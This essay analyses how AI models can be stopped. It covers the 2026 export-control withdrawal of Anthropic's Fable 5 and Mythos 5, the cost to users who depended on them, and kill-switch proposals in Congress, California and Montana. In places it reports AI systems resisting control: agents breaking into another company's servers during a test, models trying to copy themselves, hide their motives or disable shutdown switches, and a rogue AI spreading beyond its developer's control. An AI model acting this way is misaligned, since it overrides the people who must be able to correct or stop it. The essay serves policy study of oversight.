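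None of this kept the model running. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have faced financial and civil penalties if it had not complied, and Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open conflict with the government could have hindered. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply-chain risk" in March after the two failed to agree on a contract. Authority to stop the model was not much of an obstacle, because the government could impose its decision on one company within its reach and leave the legal questions for later.

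### Why access returned

Anthropic and the government settled the dispute with a technical change and a set of promises. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the method in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that method in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to share information about attempts to get round the models' safeguards. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June referred to such commitments.

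On 12 June an official had told Axios of a different condition, that the model would have to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic's account of the settlement does not mention this condition. The lifting of the controls therefore does not show that the new classifier removed the danger that concerned the government.

It is also unclear how much danger the withdrawal removed. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and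 had read the report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to it. An administration official disagreed, saying other models fell below the level of risk Mythos had reached.

If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal hardly hindered attackers, because they could use the same substitutes as everyone else. That argument applies only to the abilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Withdrawing Mythos 5 could therefore have denied attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, but it also denied those abilities to defenders.

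### What the users lost

Most users of Fable 5 could switch to another model. GitHub (2026) told its customers that all the other Claude models remained available. The Next Web reported that developers went back to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and called the step down significant for coding-heavy work.

The effect on organisations was also limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to the consultancy Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026). Many developers were still evaluating the model, and hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around it in that time. On GitHub's business plans, Fable 5 was off until an administrator switched it on, and some administrators had probably not done so yet.

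A company could still have come to rely on Fable 5 without deciding to. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that some software automatically adopts its supplier's newest model. An internal tool that ran on an Opus model on Monday might have switched to Fable 5 by Wednesday and failed on Friday night. The article advises firms to check which model each of their tools and agents uses.

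Users of Mythos 5 probably had more trouble finding a substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that losing the model set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. These allies also waited longest for its return, as Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June, after American organisations on the government's list had the model back. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as commercially costly but gives no figure.

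OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is a useful comparison because people had used that model for more than a year. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI considered GPT-5 more capable, and for many tasks it probably was, but some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and missed its manner. This attachment, a pressure that Sourbut had foreseen, delayed the withdrawal by about six months. The delay did OpenAI little harm, since no one was claiming that GPT-4o had to be withdrawn immediately for reasons of national security.

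### Use is not dependence

Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is how many people the company could reach, and far fewer can have needed the model for anything important after three days. OpenAI's counts of weekly ChatGPT users have a similar weakness, because they include both people who asked for a recipe and people who run a business with it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but a shop that writes one advertisement a month with a chatbot and a bank that screens every payment with AI can both answer yes.

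Spending is a slightly better guide. The payments company Ramp analysed the transactions of 70,000 American firms and found that Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at 11 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal in *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*. Firms were keeping the expensive model for their hardest tasks and giving routine work to cheaper ones. Since Fable 5 costs more, it probably did less than 11 per cent of the work. But cheaper models are most likely to fail at the hardest tasks, so firms could depend heavily on Fable 5 even if it made up a small share of their spending.

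Working out what would fail without a model requires knowing what each user would do instead, how much worse the result would be, and how long the user could wait. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent enters new clients in the billing system, runs the compliance checks and sends out the contracts. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but a loss lasting weeks or months could be disastrous. Two firms that use the same agent equally often can differ greatly in how long they could manage without it, for instance if only one still has an employee who knows how to do the work.

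Interruptions offer a way to measure dependence. On 16 July 2026, a fault at the supplier caused errors for four and a half hours for people using Fable 5 through GitHub's coding assistant. On average 1.4 per cent of requests failed, but at the worst point almost 31 per cent did. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that users could switch to another model. A researcher could measure how much work teams finished before, during and after such a fault, and compare them with teams that never used Fable 5. The difference would show how far the first group depended on Fable 5 while other models were available. It would not show how far they depended on AI in general, because almost all of them could have kept using AI.

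The June suspension has the same limitation. It lasted much longer than the July fault, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran throughout.

### Stopping one model and stopping all of them

The harm a shutdown does depends on what is left afterwards. Only the first row of the table describes something that happened in June.

| What stops | What users could turn to |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models, or another company's |
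| All of Anthropic's models | Other companies' models |
| All models that American companies host | Models hosted abroad, or copies that users have downloaded |
| All large language models | Older software, and people |

The disruption would grow faster than the number of models stopped, because the remaining models would have to take over the work. If the stopped models were doing a tenth of it, the rest would have to do about 11 per cent more than before. If they were doing half, the rest would have to do twice as much, and if they were doing nine-tenths, ten times as much. Eventually the remaining companies would run out of computers, much as the last power lines into Italy could not carry the load of those that had failed. This problem hardly arose in June, because a company that withdraws only one model can run another on the same machines.

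A substitute can also fail along with the model it replaces. A firm that switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is protected from an order against Fable 5 but not from a fault at Anthropic. Gartner advises companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to decide which approved alternative to use for each task, including models from OpenAI and Google. That would protect them if Anthropic failed, but not if the US government acted against all three companies.

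A single government can influence several AI companies at once. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. However, holding back a new model does not harm existing work, because nobody relies on it yet. The government did not restrict the older OpenAI and Anthropic models, which were the ones most people were using.

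An order covering every model would also be hard to enforce on models that anyone can download, an obstacle that was absent in June. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released such models. The US government could not stop a downloadable model everywhere by writing to one chief executive. According to Mondaq's commentary, a remote shutdown is harder on equipment the user controls, since the user may be able to disable the shutdown mechanism.

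The case suggests a kind of off switch for agent ecosystems that Takahashi did not discuss. Agents that belong to thousands of different owners can run on the same model, and they all stop if its developer withdraws it, unless their owners have arranged a replacement. If a million agents ran on models from four companies, those companies could halt the network even if nobody controlled the agents themselves. Like Anthropic's withdrawal, this would be indiscriminate, stopping a hospital's agents along with any that were causing harm. It would also be more disruptive the more work people had handed over to agents.

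For some tasks no other model would be good enough, and Gartner expects those to "fail back" to people. This was easy in June 2026, when people still knew how they had worked the week before. A firm that had used agents for ten years might have nobody left who could do the job, and hiring and training people takes longer than 18 days. Mondaq's commentary recommends that businesses keep AI out of processes they cannot do without, test manual alternatives and consider older models, which governments have less reason to withdraw. These precautions would make stopping less disruptive, but firms have to pay for them every year. Takahashi expects savings from automation to drive the spread of agents, and those savings come partly from no longer paying people to do the work.

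## Laws and plans for an emergency stop

The US government stopped Fable 5 in June 2026 with export controls, which were not designed for that purpose. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed powers designed for stopping AI. The proposals differ in what they would stop, who would give the order, what would happen to people who depend on the system, and whether the stop would reach copies outside the operator's control. None had become law by mid-November 2026. Montana has had a law on AI in critical infrastructure since 2025, but the legislature removed its shutdown requirement before passing it.

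### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to require kill switches for frontier AI systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, and lawmakers cited the attack in support of the bill (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). But Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, so he had begun work on it before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

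That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company with a dangerous model and no revenue in the previous year would not be covered unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definitions, which it would have to update every year.

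Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but only once a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
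- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is broad enough to allow an order before anyone is hurt. But the draft would probably not have authorised the June withdrawal of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, so the danger came from users rather than from a system with a goal of its own.

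It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count as an incident. The definitions of all four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. But the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke into another company's servers. Congress could clarify this by adding one sentence to the draft.

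The draft establishes authority more clearly than export law did. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but a request to the department would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

The draft does less for people who depend on the system. The company would have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, but the draft sets no notice period. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. But the department need not require any of these measures, and nothing obliges customers to keep a backup ready.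 TechRepublic notes the resulting concern about business continuity.

No clause deals with copies of a model that run on other people's computers. A developer that only publishes its model for download would apparently not be covered, since it hosts nothing. When the department updates the definitions, it must take account of how developers release their models, and it might try to widen the definitions. Even then, an order to the developer would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

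Two of the draft's time limits are too long for incidents that develop this quickly. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, long after it had stopped the tests. The draft also excuses any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could spend a month repairing a broken off switch without breaking the law.

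### A button for companies to press

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer, not the government, would be responsible for deciding when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because a single objection defeats such a request, the outcome doesn't show how many senators support the idea. The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on this or two other AI bills.

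A developer knows its system better than an official does and can act without waiting for a legal finding. OpenAI stopped its tests on the day it learned what its agents had done, but a legal duty to have a stop button would not have helped it find out any sooner. A developer may also choose not to stop its system. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only when ordered to, so if the government was right about the danger, a button that only Anthropic could press would not have been enough.

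Paul warned that an open-ended rule could apply to AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A revenue threshold like the one in Lieu's draft would exempt most makers of such software, but their customers could still lose the use of it, because a prescription checker that runs on a large company's model stops working when that model is shut down. Paul's example is therefore better evidence of the risk of depending on large models than of a problem with the bill's scope. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee first study the dangers of superintelligence. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could mean further delay.

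### California's proposed shutdown power

An executive order signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September 2026 gave California's state agencies until 16 November to report on whether an AI kill switch was feasible, according to the Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not impose a switch, though newspapers widely described it as being about one. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agencies also had to consider whether a switch would be effective and whether independent experts could keep verifying that it worked.

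Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and modified versions that they controlled.

The agencies' report goes further than the order by proposing that the state be able to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. A shutdown order would take effect immediately unless a court suspended it at the developer's request. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, UA.News' summary of the report,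 notes that the proposals are not binding until the legislature acts.

The developer would have the first duty to respond. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. This arrangement combines Kennedy's approach with Lieu's and, in theory, would have covered both of the summer's cases. The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

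California's officials could act before an incident, whereas under Lieu's draft the secretary would have to wait for one. Acting early prevents more harm but depends on a forecast. To show that a catastrophe is imminent, an official has to judge what a system is about to do, and Takahashi thinks nobody could make that kind of prediction when many agents are involved. The other ground, a serious risk of losing control, is easier to establish because it concerns the present state of the controls. The message board that OpenAI's staff found in June would have been evidence of such a risk.

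The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes the proposed switch. Companies would work with their cloud providers on procedures to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the article, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The proposal therefore relies mostly on preventing copies, which does not address models that developers have chosen to publish.

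*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the shutdown power as part of a wider plan with mandatory standards and independent testing. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, has said he wants to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

### Montana's rule for critical infrastructure

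Montana's Right to Compute Act is mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers. The state may restrict that right only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state official who wanted to order a shutdown would have to meet that test.

The original bill had a stronger rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required them to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, and to review and test each year a plan for running the facility without the AI. The enacted law instead requires a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of recognised standards, and this policy does not have to include an off switch.

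| | What stops | Who decides | Help for those who depend on it | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | A large company's model, or access to it | Secretary of homeland security | Notice where practicable; backups only considered | Not covered |
| California's recommendations | Dangerous models, by the mildest sufficient measure | The company first, then the state | Order ends when the danger does | Tests to prevent copying; existing copies hard to stop |
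| Montana's original bill | The AI's control of a facility | The facility's operator | A tested plan for working without the AI | Unimportant if the AI has lost control |
| Montana's enacted law | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | Left to the operator's policy | Not covered |

Under the original Montana rule, unlike the larger proposals, the number of copies of a model running elsewhere would matter little, because a waterworks would only need to disconnect the AI from its own pumps. The rule would also have preserved the skills and equipment needed to run the pumps by hand, which makes stopping the AI less disruptive. But it protects one facility at a time, and the operator has to pay for people and drills that may never be needed. It would also do nothing about an agent that attacks from outside.

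### Stopping a payment already sent

Stopping one firm's agent may not stop what it has already set in motion at another firm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. When one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system. When several organisations agree on shared rules, each can act directly only on its own agents. In open environments, such as the public internet, an agent may meet others whose owners it cannot identify and with which it has no agreed rules.

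Suppose a manufacturer's payment agent has begun sending money to the wrong accounts:

1. At 10:00:00 it instructs an agent at a payments firm to transfer £40,000. The second agent accepts.
2. At 10:00:05 an employee notices the fault and stops the manufacturer's agent.
3. At 10:00:30 the payments firm's agent, which has no reason to doubt the instruction, sends the money.
4. At 11:00 the employee starts a repaired agent from a copy saved that morning. The copy has no record of the instruction, so the agent pays the invoice again, this time to the right account.

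The manufacturer paid twice even though the switch worked. A larger firm would have many such instructions in progress. The average number is the rate at which the agent sends them multiplied by the time each takes to complete. An agent that sends 20 instructions a second, each taking 30 seconds, has about 600 in progress when somebody decides to stop it. If the stop takes five minutes, the agent sends another 6,000 before it takes effect.

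The effect of a stop also depends on what is cut. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on cutting agents' network access and their link to the model. An agent consists of a language model that makes the decisions and software that carries them out. Without the model, the agent can make no new decisions, but the software may go on sending instructions already queued. Cutting network access stops those too, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the £40,000, so the manufacturer needs another way to reach the payments firm, perhaps a phone line staffed at all hours.

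If both agents belonged to the manufacturer, it could stop them together. Two firms with a contract could agree to honour each other's cancellations and to have the payments agent hold large transfers for a minute in case a cancellation arrives. They could also give every instruction a unique number, so that the payments agent recognises repeats, and keep the record of instructions outside the agents. On an open network, the manufacturer might have no contract with the recipient and might not know whom to contact. Lieu's draft would not fill this gap. It requires notice to operators and users of the stopped system, and the payments firm, whose agent may run on another company's model, is neither.

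A stand-down drill could expose such faults before an emergency. The operator tells a team of agents to stop during ordinary work, then checks which ones carry on, what they had already asked others to do, and whether the work can resume without losing or repeating anything. A drill within one firm would miss the second payment agent, so the firms would have to run it jointly. They would also have to repeat it after changing the agents, because earlier results would be little evidence of how the changed system would respond.

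The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and found that firms rarely choose to connect agents. A typical system passes a customer's question from one agent to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. The sample is small and the market is changing fast, but the findings suggest that companies' agents now depend on each other much less than the ecosystem scenario assumes. Firms still have time to agree on cancellation rules before they have thousands of connections to change.

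### Stopping a rogue AI everywhere

None of these proposals would be enough against an AI that had spread around the world on computers its developer did not control. Michael Vermeer considered three responses to such an AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation: specialised AI programs that would hunt it or compete with it for computers, a worldwide internet shutdown, and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. He concluded that existing tools might not be effective and that the side effects could be severe.

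A program able to defeat a capable AI on millions of machines might itself escape control. A complete internet shutdown would not stop a system with enough hardware in one place. Electromagnetic pulses would damage the hardware directly, but they would also damage the power supply, hospitals and communications that people would need afterwards. Even if a government accepted that harm, shielded equipment could survive.

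This is the strongest case for Takahashi's claim about shutdown, because the obstacles reinforce each other: the system is everywhere, stopping it harms everyone, and no authority has jurisdiction worldwide. But it involves a hostile system that has already spread, rather than the network of useful agents that Takahashi describes. Acting early would also help most in this case, because one company can still stop a model that has not left its servers.

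### Whether a kill switch is worth having

Critics object that the name overstates what the switch can do. Semafor points out that a capable model may detect that it could be switched off and try to prevent it, such as by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already been caught trying all three. Attempts in tests don't show that a model could succeed against a competent operator, but they are a reason to keep the switch out of the model's reach. Governments have also had doubts. Besides Newsom's earlier veto, the British government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

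Supporters can answer that a stop can be useful without being total. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for intermediate steps and cites the June withdrawal. Lieu's draft lists such steps, and California's requirement to use the mildest sufficient measure also favours them. But a partial stop is not necessarily safer. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a pause for the whole E-mini market helped, while separate pauses at individual firms made matters worse.

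The other main objection is that someone will trigger a stop by mistake. How serious this is depends on how often alarms are false and what a stop costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous loss of control occurs on one day in 1,000 and would do $1 billion of harm. A monitoring system detects 99 per cent of these events but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it would raise about ten false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of being real.

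| Response to an alarm | Cost of the response | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds | Average result at a 9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system and suspend suspicious accounts | $5 million | $500 million | 1% | Gain of $40 million |
| Shut the system down | $100 million | $900 million | 11% | Loss of $19 million |

With these numbers, an operator should respond to every alarm with the partial stop and shut everything down only when other evidence raises the chance of danger above about 24 per cent. An operator who could only shut everything down would do better to ignore the alarms, and so would fail to act on a real one. This is the best argument for building in several degrees of stopping, but it weakens as the stakes rise. If the possible harm were $10 billion, with the same costs and everything else in proportion, the full shutdown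 would be the better response even at a 9 per cent chance of danger.

A mistaken order could also stay in force for days. Under Lieu's draft, a company that took its full 48 hours to object might wait five more days for an answer, and its objection would fail if the department did not reply. The draft offers no compensation to the company or its customers. A hospital that relied on the model might have to turn patients away that week, but if its staff had practised working without the model, it might face only delays. Such practice would make false alarms less harmful, so officials could act on weaker evidence.
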